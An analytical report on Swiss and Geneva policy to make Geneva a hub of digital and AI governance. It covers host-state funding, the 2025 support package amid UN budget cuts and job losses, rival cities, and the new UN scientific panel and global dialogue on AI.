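# Swiss and Geneva policy to make Geneva a centre of AI governance

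## Host-state policy and Geneva's digital strategy up to 2025

Geneva houses the European headquarters of the United Nations and several dozen other international organisations, including the World Health Organization and the World Trade Organization (WTO). "International Geneva" is the common name for these organisations and the diplomatic missions, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and conferences around them. Switzerland has hosted such organisations for about 160 years. As their host state, it grants them legal privileges, helps them find premises and protects their buildings. Since 2020 its government has tried to extend this role to digital governance, meaning the international rules, standards and institutions for the internet, data and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI).

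In June 2025 the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, sent parliament a funding request known as the "host state dispatch". According to this document, *Message concernant les mesures à mettre en œuvre pour renforcer le rôle* (2025), Switzerland hosts 46 international organisations, with most of the activity in Geneva. Of the UN's 193 member states, 183 have a mission in Geneva. Some 460 NGOs work alongside them, and about 6,500 conferences a year bring in more than 500,000 participants. The organisations and missions employ over 32,000 international staff.

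### What the host provides, and who pays for it

Each organisation signs a headquarters agreement with Switzerland, which settles its legal status and that of its staff and visiting delegates. The general rules on privileges and immunities, such as exemption from certain taxes, are set out in the Host State Act of 22 June 2007, in force since 1 January 2008, and in its ordinance. The Act also authorises federal spending for the purposes listed in Article 18, including better working and security conditions for the organisations and support for Swiss bids to host new ones. Under Article 20, the Confederation (the Swiss federal state) may give one-off or recurring grants, pay for conferences, lend staff, rooms or equipment, and set up private-law foundations. It may also make interest-free building loans for up to 50 years.

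Most of those loans pass through FIPOI, a foundation that the Confederation and the canton of Geneva created in 1964. FIPOI owns twelve properties worth about CHF 1 billion, including the city's main conference centre, which international organisations use at reduced rates. It also lends to organisations that build or renovate their own premises. Loans since 2015 total roughly CHF 900 million, of which CHF 678 million is federal money, and the borrowers have always repaid on time.

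The other instruments are smaller but matter a good deal to an organisation deciding where to settle. Geneva is expensive, so the Confederation subsidises the rents of organisations it considers strategic. The Swiss mission to the UN in Geneva helps delegates with visas and issues identity cards to diplomats and officials. It has 28.6 of the 39.45 full-time posts that the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA) devotes to host-state work. International law obliges the host to secure the perimeter of the organisations' sites, and the Confederation pays 65% of the cost and the canton 35%.

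Foreign affairs are a federal matter under the Swiss constitution, so the Confederation makes the treaties and leads host-state policy. Its main host-state credit was CHF 24.7 million in 2024. The canton supplies land, buildings, police and schools, and pays about CHF 7 million a year in subsidies on top of its share of security and construction. Part of this money covers rent for the missions of the poorest countries and for some NGOs, which get little direct help from the Confederation. The city of Geneva contributes to the welcome centre for newcomers, holds public events and promotes diplomacy between cities. Genève internationale's *International Geneva Documentation* lists the texts on cooperation between the three levels of government: a 2012 agreement between the Confederation and the canton on a joint standing group, and a 2019 joint declaration by all three.

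### The two sides of the account

Official estimates of International Geneva's economic contribution look generous. The Swiss Federal Council puts spending by the public international sector at about CHF 4 billion a year as of 2023. Citing the canton's statistics office, it says International Geneva contributes 11.4% of the canton's GDP and about 1% of Switzerland's. A study for the Fondation pour Genève, which supports International Geneva, estimated that each full-time job in the sector creates about half an additional job in the Lake Geneva region.

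Little of this reaches the federal treasury. According to the same study, direct federal tax receipts were about CHF 124 million in 2019 and direct public costs were CHF 152.7 million, a net cost to the Confederation of about CHF 28.7 million a year.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things in different years. The CHF 4 billion is money spent in the economy, while the CHF 28.7 million is the balance of one level of government and amounts to less than 1% of that spending. On these numbers, International Geneva is cheap for the country as a whole. The numbers do not show whether additional subsidies would pay off, which depends on which organisations would leave, or never come, without them. The dispatch asserts, without an estimate, that financial incentives are crucial for attracting and keeping organisations.

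The government's argument is only partly economic. Switzerland has a mid-sized, export-dependent economy and limited power, and it wants international rules to bind larger states. Hosting the organisations that draft those rules gives it visibility and access. Whether the argument applies to digital technology depends on how much digital rule-making takes place in Geneva.

### Does half of digital policy happen in Geneva?

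A good deal does, and much of it owes nothing to Swiss planning. Kohler and Zahn, in *Closing the Digital Geneva Gap*, an article by two analysts for the Swiss foreign-policy think tank foraus, point out that the organisations in Geneva mattered for digital governance independently of any Swiss strategy. The main ones that touch AI are these:

- The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, develops telecommunications standards and organises the AI for Good summit.
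- The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write technical standards, including standards for AI systems.
- A group of WTO members has negotiated rules on digital trade since 2019, which bear on the cross-border data flows that AI developers rely on.
- The World Intellectual Property Organization, the World Health Organization and the UN Human Rights Council meet AI in their own fields, for instance in copyright, medicine and privacy.

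Geneva has also had a branch of what is now the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies since 2024. Most of the older bodies treat AI as one more aspect of a subject they already handled, and none of them has a mandate over AI as such.

Swiss officials often sum up this concentration with a single figure. In the 2025 dispatch, the Federal Council writes that 50% of global digital policy is negotiated in Geneva, citing the 2023 atlas of the Geneva Internet Platform (GIP), a Swiss-funded information and meeting service. The figure is older than the atlas, and sources differ on what it measures. In Genève internationale's *Interview with Jovan Kurbalija, Director of the DiploFoundation* (2014), the platform's head said his own team's study had found that more than 50% of "Internet-related policy processes" took place in Geneva. In *Internet Governance in International Geneva* (2020),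 a survey for the Fondation pour Genève, the economist Kende wrote that Geneva addresses 50% of the digital policy *issues* mapped by the GIP. The FDFA's *Geneva* (2022) states, without giving a source, that over 50% of international *talks* on digital governance take place there.

Saying that half of all issues are negotiated in Geneva is a much stronger claim than saying that half are addressed there. An issue is a topic, such as privacy, and it counts as addressed in Geneva if one committee there discusses it, even if legislators in Brussels and diplomats in New York are discussing it too. Several cities could therefore each address half of all issues at the same time. "Negotiated" implies that states bargain over texts, and that half of all such bargaining in the world takes place in Geneva.

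Digital Watch's *Geneva Digital Atlas* cannot support the 50% claim. It sorts digital policy into more than 40 areas and catalogues the events, instruments and initiatives of 46 actors in Geneva, with data up to February 2023. It covers only Geneva, and calculating the city's share of the world total would require comparable data for Brussels, New York, Paris and other centres. The atlas's web page includes neither that comparison nor the 50% figure.

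The Geneva Internet Platform (GIP), which maps Geneva's digital bodies, also has close ties to the Swiss authorities that promote the city as a digital centre. According to *About GIP*, the FDFA and the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) initiated the platform in 2014, and both sit on its steering committee with the canton. DiploFoundation, a Swiss-Maltese NGO that trains diplomats, runs it. Kurbalija put the Swiss contribution at under half a million francs a year in 2014. The mapping method goes back to a 2012 study that the FDFA commissioned.

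In July 2024, a journalist's investigation prompted a public debate on Geneva's standing, recorded in Digital Watch's *Experts Debate Switzerland’s Future as a Digital Governance Leader* (2024). Kurbalija pointed to some 600 pages that list the relevant working groups, committees and standards bodies one by one. This catalogue is still good evidence of breadth. But the 50% can plausibly stand only for breadth, and the published material supports no more than Kende's wording, which refers to issues that somebody in Geneva works on. Kende's survey also usefully notes that two binding treaties on digital matters, the Budapest Convention on cybercrime and a convention on data protection, came out of the Council of Europe in Strasbourg, and that the main UN talks on how states should behave in cyberspace ran from New York.

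### From the 2003 summit to the 2020 strategy

Geneva's claim to the field dates from the World Summit on the Information Society, which the ITU convened in two phases, in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. The summit was meant to address unequal access to information technology, but preparations soon turned into a dispute over ICANN, the private American non-profit that manages internet domain names and was then overseen by the US government. Some governments wanted an intergovernmental body to take over, but Kende recounts that they could not agree, and ICANN kept its role. The summit produced an annual discussion meeting, the Internet Governance Forum, with a secretariat in Geneva. It also established the "multi-stakeholder" approach, under which companies, engineers and civil society take part in policy discussions alongside governments.

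Thomas Schneider, the OFCOM ambassador who took part in the 2024 debate, recalled that the government first asked parliament for 10 million francs to host the Geneva phase and ended up asking for more than 20 million, not counting officials' working hours. He argued that a small country could not do this every year and had to choose carefully which processes to back.

On 28 September 2017 Claude Béglé, a member of the National Council (the lower house of parliament), submitted postulate 17.3789, which called on the government to examine and report on how Switzerland could become the "global epicentre" of international governance in cyberspace. He also suggested a kind of Geneva Convention for digitalisation, with a neutral organisation in Geneva to implement it. The government agreed to examine the question but did not accept the proposed convention, which it thought almost impossible to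 achieve. The National Council adopted the postulate in March 2018 by 113 votes to 78.

The answer was the Swiss Federal Council's *Digital Foreign Policy Strategy 2021-24* (2020), which the government approved on 4 November 2020. It explains the refusal of a convention at more length. Western states feared that a new treaty would weaken the principle that existing international law already applies online in full. Governments were also divided between state-led and decentralised models of the internet. The strategy preferred to clarify existing rules and add new ones only where it found a gap. It organised the work in four fields of action:

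- *Digital governance* covers international rules and institutions, help for developing countries, the role of International Geneva and cooperation between scientists and diplomats.
- *Prosperity and sustainable development* covers digital trade, data flows, financial technology and the use of digital tools in aid.
- *Cybersecurity* covers the application of international law to cyber operations, measures to build confidence between states, and Swiss mediation.
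- *Digital self-determination* means that individuals should have access to the data collected about them and a say in its use. AI came under this heading, with a promise to support "moderate regulation" that allows its use and counters specific risks.

The government committed to attracting the "institutional pillars" of any future digital governance system to Geneva and to strengthening those already there, especially the secretariat of the Internet Governance Forum. It wanted the GIP to do more to carry out the UN Secretary-General's 2020 roadmap for digital cooperation, and it wanted international organisations in Switzerland to be able to store their data safely in the country. Its "specific ideas for the future" included the UN's planned technology envoy and an international AI centre. The chapter on Geneva gives no sum or deadline for any of these, and it refers to the 2019 host state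 dispatch for infrastructure.

The strategy was also presented as more ambitious than its text. It aims to make Geneva *a* leading centre for *debate* on digitalisation and technology. The FDFA's *Coherent foreign policy in the digital space* (2020), published the same day, states that Switzerland intends to become *the* global centre for digital governance. A host state can achieve the first aim, but the second depends on where other governments agree to take decisions.

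### Three bodies between experts and diplomats

In practice, Swiss policy has relied on small organisations that provide expertise to negotiators. The Geneva Internet Platform (GIP) is the oldest of the three most important ones. It briefs permanent missions, trains diplomats and runs the Digital Watch observatory, which tracks more than 40 policy areas. It mainly benefits small and developing countries, whose missions cannot follow all of the more than 100 venues that Kurbalija counted in 2014.

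The Confederation and the canton created the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA) in 2019. Its main product is the *Science Breakthrough Radar*, a yearly publication on some 40 scientific topics with forecasts at 5, 10 and 25 years. The radar is meant to tell diplomats about a technology while there is still time to agree on rules for it. By the Swiss Federal Council's count, more than 2,100 scientists from 87 countries have contributed since 2021, and the radar has recorded 348 expected breakthroughs. In 2023 GESDA launched the Open Quantum Institute, which CERN, the particle physics laboratory outside Geneva, is hosting for a three-year pilot. The institute looks for uses of quantum computing that serve the UN's development goals and tries to widen access to quantum computers. Switzerland also drew on GESDA during its term on the UN Security Council, when it led the drafting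 of a statement that for the first time recognised the role of science in the Council's work.

The Geneva Science-Policy Interface (GSPI), based at the University of Geneva, matches researchers with international organisations that need their knowledge and advises both sides on how to work together.

The evidence for all three mostly shows activity, such as consulting scientists, training diplomats and launching institutes. The Security Council statement is the clearest example of an effect on a diplomatic text, but it concerned science in general, not AI.

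### The critics, and what happened to the strategy

Kohler and Zahn read all the Swiss documents on digital foreign policy and welcomed their ambition. They argued, however, that political support fell short of it, and cited two cases as evidence.

One case is the UN International Computing Centre, which has had its headquarters in Geneva since 1971 and supplies UN agencies with software, cloud services and cybersecurity. In 2012 it opened an office in Valencia, now by far its largest, because Spain was willing to share the cost, even though Spain has no large UN community and no explicit strategy for a digital one. The other is the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the largest recipient of FDFA money. It set up its "delegation for cyberspace" in Luxembourg, apparently mainly because Luxembourg offers "data embassies", parts of a data centre that are exempt from local jurisdiction.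 One of the two authors had asked the FDFA informally in 2020 whether Switzerland was working on data embassies too, and was told that it was feasible but would take "political will". Both authors also doubted that GESDA's forecasts had influenced actual rule-making.

Two cases do not establish a trend, since organisations move for many reasons, but other observers found similar weaknesses. Kende noted in 2020 that Microsoft was the only internet company with a permanent policy office in Geneva, and that the NGOs specialising in internet issues were based elsewhere. This fits poorly with the approach Geneva advertises, in which companies and civil society take part. At the 2024 debate Grégoire Barbey, the *Le Temps* journalist whose investigation had prompted it, reported that NGOs were short of donors and that the Internet Society had closed its Geneva office to save money for its mission.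 Schneider warned against reading too much into one closure and noted that ICANN's incoming chief executive would work from Geneva. Francesca Bosco of the CyberPeace Institute, a Geneva NGO, thought long-term planning was scarcer than money.

The government has since moved some way towards the critics' position on data storage. A cyberattack on the ICRC in January 2022 made the matter urgent, and the 2025 dispatch includes financial support for organisations that want to keep their data in existing Swiss data centres. It does not offer them a legal exemption like Luxembourg's.

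The digital foreign policy strategy expired at the end of 2024, and there appears to be no successor. The 2025 dispatch builds instead on the government's legislative programme, the Foreign Policy Strategy 2024–27 and the national cyberstrategy. In September 2025 the FDFA described its digital unit as a section within the Prosperity and Sustainability Division, still in a transitional phase and guided by the Foreign Policy Strategy. The department said it had moved the unit because digital questions cut across other subjects and would benefit from a broader structure. Two objectives in the Foreign Policy Strategy now cover this area. Objective 11 aims to make International Geneva more competitive, particularly in digitalisation, science diplomacy and the environment. Objective 27 deals with new technologies and digital governance, and the section's tasks under it include strengthening Geneva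 as a hub.

Whether this bears out Kohler and Zahn is debatable. Digitalisation was one of four thematic priorities in the Foreign Policy Strategy 2020–23 and had a detailed plan of its own. In the current strategy it is an objective under democracy and governance, which looks like a step down. Geneva's own position has held up better. The main foreign policy document includes the city's digital role, and "governance of new technologies" is one of the four fields of action in the 2025 dispatch, with a budget of about CHF 3.4 million a year. The government plans to assess the results in 2028, partly by whether more events and newly established organisations in digital and science diplomacy have come to Geneva.

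## Federal and cantonal money during the UN funding crisis, 2025 and 2026

The Federal Council drew up the 2025 dispatch while the organisations in Geneva were losing their largest donor. After Donald Trump returned to the US presidency in January 2025, his administration froze most foreign aid, left the World Health Organization (WHO) and stopped funding several UN bodies. Other governments cut their contributions too, partly to spend more on defence. *Geopolitical Transformations and the Near Future of International Geneva* (Beatty, Conde and Bokung, 2026) reports that in 2023 the United States gave USD 3.93 billion of the USD 18.7 billion that the 21 largest Geneva-based organisations received, three times as much as Germany, the next largest donor. By June 2026 the United States also owed the UN USD 4 billion in unpaid dues.

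The UN responded with UN80, a reform programme to cut costs, set priorities among its mandates and simplify its structures. Switzerland supports these aims, but one obvious way to save money is to move staff somewhere cheaper. Geneva ranks second on the UN's cost index for its duty stations, below Hong Kong and slightly above New York.

### How many jobs Geneva has lost

In May 2026 Reuters surveyed a dozen agencies and local authorities and counted more than 3,000 Geneva jobs that had disappeared since 2025 or were moving to cheaper locations, including about a fifth of UN posts (TimesLIVE, *UN presence in Geneva shrinks amid waning funding and US support*). The FDFA's figure, released in September, was slightly lower. Staff at international organisations in Geneva fell from 25,696 in 2024 to just under 23,000 almost two years later, a loss of more than 2,800 posts, or 11%, which the department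 called smaller than feared (La Télé, *Genève internationale*, 2026).

The two counts are broadly compatible. Reuters included jobs that were still due to move, while the FDFA compared total staff at two dates. The FDFA's total also seems to cover organisations outside the UN, such as CERN, which would explain how the UN could lose a fifth of its posts while the whole sector lost only a tenth. That total leaves out NGOs, so the full loss is larger. Kawczynska (2026) reported in *What's next?* that more than 1,300 aid workers had been laid off in Geneva over the previous year, but some may also be in the other counts.

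The losses are very uneven. The International Organization for Migration (IOM)'s Geneva staff fell from about 1,000 to 600. Unicef, the UN children's agency, is transferring about 70% of its 400 Geneva staff. The UN human rights office is leaving its headquarters, the Palais Wilson, for a wing of the main UN complex, and the refugee agency UNHCR is set to replace it, according to Swissinfo's *UNHCR set for Geneva Palais Wilson move following cuts* (2026). The governing body of the International Labour Organization (ILO) approved a plan in November 2026 to cut the equivalent of 120 full-time posts. The staff union says that nearly 600 people have had to leave since 2025, according to La Télé's *Mobilisation des employés de l’OIT à Genève face aux coupes de postes* (2026).

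These agencies work on aid, labour and human rights. None of the large cuts in these reports affects the bodies that write technical standards for AI. The crisis still matters for Geneva's digital ambitions, because the Federal Council's main argument for governing new technologies there is that many different organisations are based close together. An AI body gains less from settling in Geneva if much of the ILO has moved to Turin.

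### The competitors

Swiss officials say about 20 states are using the crisis to attract UN agencies or parts of them. They named Austria, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates to the Financial Times, whose article Swissinfo published as *Rival cities vie to ‘poach’ international organisations from Geneva*. One official said some governments offer money for every employee they can move. World Radio Switzerland also reported that Austria and Italy were campaigning for major institutions.

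| City | What it seeks or offers | What it has won or may win | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | A cheaper location for UN staff | Part of Unicef's Geneva operation | World Radio Switzerland |
| Turin | An existing ILO training centre | Some ILO staff and functions | Swissinfo |
| Lyon | A role as a hub for health governance | Some WHO headquarters functions, as proposed by the WHO | Swissinfo |
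| Valencia | A role as a centre for digitalisation and data | No new gain named | Swissinfo |
| Bonn | Growth around its environmental institutions | No new gain named | Swissinfo |
| Vienna | A larger presence as a UN hub | No new gain named | Swissinfo |
| Doha | Generous financial offers and a record in mediation | New bodies or large conferences between 2020 and 2024 | Swissinfo, Swiss Federal Council |

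Kazakhstan and Rwanda are also seeking UN offices. Of the cities in the table, Valencia competes most directly with Geneva's digital plans, and it already has the largest office of the UN's computing centre.

The officials who speak of "blatant poaching" represent a competitor, and some of the departures can be explained without poaching. The IOM has moved jobs to Thessaloniki, Nairobi, Bangkok and Panama, and its director general, Amy Pope, told Reuters that it did not need "a huge footprint in Geneva". Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, thinks it makes little sense to keep so many UN jobs in expensive cities. A US State Department official called Geneva a sensible place for UN staff to meet governments, but not necessarily for back-office work.

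The Swiss reply that the savings are often overstated, because an organisation that moves has to rebuild its conference facilities, administrative support and diplomatic contacts. This argument is more convincing for negotiations than for payroll or procurement. Switzerland can probably do little to keep routine administration in one of the UN's most expensive cities, and officials say they are not trying to outspend their rivals.

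### What the CHF 269 million consists of

On 20 June 2025 the Federal Council announced a package of CHF 269.1 million. FDFA's *The Federal Council is strengthening International Geneva's position* (2025) sets out its parts:

- *Suspended loan repayments, CHF 38.7 million.* Organisations that ask for it can stop repaying their federal building loans in 2025 and 2026.
- *Urgent measures for 2025, CHF 21.75 million.* The money is for infrastructure, conferences and data management.
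- *The host state dispatch for 2026 to 2029, CHF 130.4 million.* It includes another CHF 21.5 million of urgent measures for 2026.
- *A loan to FIPOI, the buildings foundation, of CHF 78 million.* It is free of interest and runs for 50 years.

These figures add up to about 250,000 less than the official total, because the dispatch gives a slightly higher figure for the urgent measures.

The package total overstates the federal effort. The suspended repayments and the FIPOI loan account for CHF 116.7 million, or 43% of the package, and the Confederation expects to get that money back. The government's financial plan already included CHF 104 million of the dispatch. The new grants therefore total about CHF 48 million, consisting of the two sets of urgent measures and a CHF 4.9 million increase in the regular budget, which the FDFA has to offset with savings elsewhere in the department. Interest-free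 credit is also a subsidy, but the government does not publish its value.

Most of the new money comes in 2026. The spending ceiling in the dispatch, which excludes CHF 7.8 million for perimeter security, is CHF 46.4 million that year and then drops to about CHF 25 million a year, close to the CHF 24.7 million of 2024. The urgent measures for 2026 add CHF 5 million to rent subsidies and CHF 5 million for strategically important conferences and the delegations that attend them. A further CHF 4.9 million lets international organisations use the main conference centre for free, CHF 5 million helps them store data in Switzerland, and CHF 1.6 million is for persuading the last ten UN members without a Geneva mission to open one.

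The FIPOI loan pays for part of a longer building programme. The main conference centre, the UNHCR headquarters, the International Trade Centre and an administrative centre need urgent renovation between 2026 and 2035, at an estimated cost of CHF 200 million. FIPOI cannot afford this alone, so it will get the federal loan, CHF 52 million from the canton and an extra federal subsidy of CHF 2.8 million a year for at least a decade. It also plans to raise rents and sell some buildings. The other eight properties have also gone without sufficient maintenance, and no one has yet reliably estimated the cost of renovating them. The plan dates from before UNHCR's expected move to the Palais Wilson, so at least one of the four projects may need to be reconsidered.

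### Jobs in return for relief

The suspension of loan repayments is conditional on the activities and jobs "essential" to International Geneva staying in the city for ten years. This is the package's clearest attempt to get something in return for the money. The government sets the conditions for the other urgent measures case by case.

It is hard to tell how strongly the clause binds anyone, because the dispatch neither defines "essential" nor sets a penalty for an organisation that leaves anyway. An organisation could move hundreds of support staff and still argue that it had kept its essential jobs. The benefit it gets in exchange is also modest, since it only defers payment of the money it owes.

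Financing an organisation's building does not guarantee how many staff it keeps in Geneva, as the IOM shows. In September 2025 the cantonal parliament approved a CHF 21.6 million loan to FIPOI to demolish and rebuild the IOM's headquarters (Grand Conseil de Genève, *Loi ouvrant un crédit d'investissement*, 2025). By May 2026 the IOM had cut its Geneva staff by 40%. Even so, the new building may well keep the headquarters in the city.

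### How much is for digital matters

"Governance of new technologies" receives CHF 13.52 million over the four years, about 10% of the CHF 130.4 million dispatch. A more generous count adds CHF 10.4 million for "platforms" (including the federal grant to the Geneva Internet Platform), CHF 4 million for digital hosting conditions and the CHF 5 million for data storage in 2026. This brings the total to about CHF 32.9 million, or 25%.

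Neither figure measures spending on AI, and the dispatch has no separate line for it. The new technologies budget supports work on science and diplomacy in general, including GESDA, which also covers quantum computing and human enhancement. The platforms include one on peacebuilding. The storage money is open to any organisation, whether or not it works on AI.

Some relevant spending also falls outside both figures. If a new AI body settles in Geneva, its start-up grant will come from a CHF 4.3 million budget line for new arrivals of every kind. Support for technology conferences comes from the general conference budget, three UN research institutes in Geneva get extra money from a different federal credit, and the 2027 AI summit has its own budget. The 25% is therefore an upper bound only for the budget lines labelled digital.

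Running the two FIPOI conference centres costs the Confederation CHF 24.8 million over the same period, nearly twice the new technologies budget. The Federal Council has yet to confirm half of the new technologies budget, the CHF 6.76 million for 2028 and 2029. It wants the bodies it supports in this field to raise more of their own money, and it will review its contribution in 2027.

### Parliament's vote and the savings that followed

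Parliament debated the spending ceiling of CHF 122.6 million. Some parties wanted to halve it to CHF 61.3 million to save money, and the left wanted to raise it to CHF 152.6 million, but both attempts failed. The National Council approved the package on 15 September 2025, and the Council of States, the upper house, followed by 36 votes to 3, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland raises funding for International Geneva*. The Canton de Genève's review of the year dates the final vote to the winter session of 2025. FDFA's *Federal measures for International Geneva*, dated 1 February 2026, still describes the Council of States debate as pending and is out of date.

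The FIPOI loan very probably passed, although neither Swissinfo nor the canton mentions it separately. The Federal Council had put the loan and the ceiling in the same dispatch, and Swissinfo reports that the government's proposal went through unchanged. The canton also counts about CHF 270 million as allocated, which is only possible with the loan included.

International Geneva faced later cuts despite the large majority. The Confederation aims to save CHF 2.4 billion in 2027 and about CHF 3 billion in each of the following two years through a savings programme. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Council set funding for three Geneva centres on security policy, mine clearance and the governance of security forces at CHF 122.3 million for 2028 to 2031. This credit is separate from the dispatch, despite the similar amount. Blick's *Le Conseil fédéral coupe dans la Genève internationale* (2026)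 reported that it is CHF 7.4 million lower than in the previous period. That reduction is larger than the CHF 4.9 million increase in the regular host-state budget under the dispatch.

### What the canton and the city added

The canton's largest contribution is CHF 52 million for FIPOI's renovations. Unlike the Confederation, the canton gives its money as a grant, which leaves FIPOI with less debt when the work is finished.

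The canton of Geneva also set up the Fondation pour l'adaptation de la Genève internationale (FAGI) with the Hans Wilsdorf Foundation, which controls the watchmaker Rolex, to help organisations through the crisis. The two planned a budget of CHF 50 million. The cantonal parliament approved the public share on 20 June 2025, the day of the federal announcement. Grand Conseil de Genève's *Loi accordant une subvention monétaire de 25 millions de francs* (2025) grants FAGI CHF 25 million and lends it staff worth CHF 239,000.

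According to the canton, FAGI now has CHF 52 million over five years because the city joined. The money is meant to help organisations and NGOs share services, work together and reorganise, not to replace lost donations. It is unclear how much FAGI has paid out so far.

NGOs get little from the federal package, although the Federal Council calls them the most vulnerable group. The canton planned CHF 10 million for them, and its parliament passed an emergency aid law that has supported many Geneva-based employees. The dispatch also lists CHF 2 million from the city for NGOs. This may be the same money that the canton now counts as part of FAGI, so adding the two could count it twice.

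The canton's grants to FIPOI, FAGI and NGOs total CHF 87 million. That is more than the roughly CHF 48 million in new federal grants, although the FIPOI money covers a decade and the comparison excludes the interest that the Confederation forgoes. The sum is large for a single canton and would be difficult to repeat. The canton's draft budget for 2027 shows a record deficit of CHF 546.2 million and a savings plan of CHF 247.7 million, according to Blick's *Le budget 2027 de Genève affiche 546 millions de déficit* (2026).

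Very little of the cantonal money has a digital purpose. The canton pays GESDA CHF 300,000 a year and set aside CHF 200,000 for cybersecurity in 2025. Its external policy plan for 2023 to 2028 commits it to making International Geneva more attractive and adapting its infrastructure, but the crisis measures include nothing specifically for AI.

### The "digital host state"

On 12 December 2025 the Federal Council adopted the Digital Switzerland Strategy 2026, which is binding on the federal administration and whose focus themes change every year. According to Digital4Planet's *Federal Council Adopts Digital Switzerland Strategy 2026*, the three themes for 2026 are digital sovereignty, the introduction of an electronic identity and Switzerland's role as a "digital host state", with particular attention to International Geneva.

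The measures under this term concern cyber resilience, secure data centres and reliable cloud services, and they extend the host's traditional duty to protect buildings to the organisations' data. They are a sensible response to the 2022 cyberattack on the Red Cross and to competition from Luxembourg and Spain, which have invested heavily in infrastructure. They have little to do with where states negotiate rules for AI, although the term suggests a plan to host digital governance. AI was one of the strategy's focus themes in 2025, because of its legal framework and its use in the federal administration, but it is not among the three for 2026.

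### How the government will judge the results

The review in 2027 covers only the new technologies budget. In 2028 the Confederation will assess the whole dispatch against three criteria:

1. *International actors and conferences.* The government wants more events and new arrivals in digital affairs, science diplomacy and the environment, and more conferences overall. It wants at least to maintain the number of organisations with headquarters in Switzerland and the number of lasting jobs in them, especially professional and senior posts.
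2. *Representation.* The number of UN members with a mission in Geneva should not fall below 183.
3. *Reputation.* The people directly concerned and the general public should see Switzerland's role as host more clearly and more favourably.

Apart from the number of missions, the criteria have no numerical starting points or targets. The Federal Council writes that the relevance of the organisations matters more than their number, and reserves the right to change some criteria before 2028. This flexibility is reasonable in a crisis, but it makes failure harder to establish. For example, a new AI secretariat with ten staff could count as progress in digital affairs, and so could a small annual workshop.

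The FDFA's September 2026 figures on these measures are mixed. Three more states had opened missions; Beatrice Ferrari, the canton's director of international affairs, counts six new missions in two years. The number of international organisations had risen by one, to 29. The figure in the government's own announcement was 43, so the FDFA must be using a narrower definition. The number of jobs has clearly fallen, but the FDFA's total does not separate the professional and senior posts that the government most wants to keep from the support posts that it may have to give up.

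## Geneva, New York and the new UN bodies on AI

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up two bodies devoted to AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the AI Dialogue). The Federal Council hopes to bring new bodies of this kind to Geneva, but the Assembly gave neither of them a headquarters. Geneva hosted the first session of the AI Dialogue in July 2026, and the second will take place in New York in May 2027.

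### What the two bodies may do

Both bodies originated in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that UN members adopted on 22 September 2024 as an annex to their Pact for the Future. The Compact committed them to a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI but left most of the details open. Costa Rica and Spain led the 2025 negotiations on these details, which produced resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025 and limited both bodies to non-military AI.

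The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from the same country or institution. Their main task is to write a yearly summary of existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can warn governments about a risk but not tell them which law to pass. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which works on a similar principle, has a permanent secretariat in Geneva, but the Assembly did not provide for a comparable one for the AI panel.

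The AI Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. They discuss international cooperation and exchange experience on subjects such as safe AI systems, human rights, open-source models and the shortage of skills and computing power in developing countries. They do not negotiate rules. For each session the President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary.

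Sessions must take place alongside existing UN meetings and alternate between Geneva and New York. The Assembly paired the 2026 session with AI for Good, the ITU's annual summit in Geneva, and the 2027 session with a UN forum on science, technology and innovation in New York.

The Secretary-General has to support both bodies "within existing resources and mandates", so there is no new secretariat for a host city to house. Governments, companies and foundations can contribute voluntarily, for instance to the travel costs of participants from developing countries. According to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), four parts of the UN share the secretariat work for the Dialogue: the ITU in Geneva, UNESCO in Paris, and the Secretary-General's executive office and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), both in New York. The ITU and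 UNESCO coordinated the first session.

ODET coordinates the UN's work on AI governance, advises its leadership on technology and supports the implementation of the Compact. It grew out of the office of the UN technology envoy, which Switzerland had included among its ideas for Geneva in its 2020 strategy. ODET has its headquarters in New York and a branch in Geneva. A 2024 draft of the Compact included a request for "a liaison presence in Geneva", which suggests more a link to the technical agencies than a second centre of decision-making.

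### What Switzerland asked for

Switzerland was initially sceptical of new UN bodies on AI. On 5 April 2024 its delegation in New York responded to the first draft of the Compact with *Pacte numérique mondial* (2024), which warned of "unnecessary duplications" that would make the system harder for small countries to follow. The delegation wanted the UN to use existing institutions and analyse the gaps before deciding how to organise new work on AI. It also objected that the draft's plans for following up the Compact duplicated the arrangements that had grown out of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), above all the Internet Governance Forum.

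The delegation maintained this position after the Compact was in place. Switzerland's *Explication de position* (2024), delivered on 7 October, insisted that the UN build the Scientific Panel and the AI Dialogue on existing mechanisms.

Switzerland did not ask in either statement for the new bodies to be based in Geneva. Its argument still favours the city, because many of the existing bodies and forums are there. Geneva hosts the Internet Governance Forum's secretariat, the annual WSIS Forum and the meetings of the UN commission on science and technology for development.

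The text became more favourable to Geneva during the 2025 negotiations. Under the opening draft of March, the first annual meeting would apparently have taken place in New York that September. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) shows that by June negotiators had reduced the September meeting to a side event and paired the 2026 session with AI for Good. They had not yet agreed on a general rule about location. The United Nations draft of 17 July includes a rule that sessions alternate between Geneva and New York.

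These drafts do not identify who proposed the changes. The Swiss Federal Council's *Rapport sur la politique extérieure 2025* counts the Geneva session as a negotiating success for Switzerland. This is plausible given how the text developed, but it is the government's own assessment, and the ITU also stood to gain from pairing the session with its summit.

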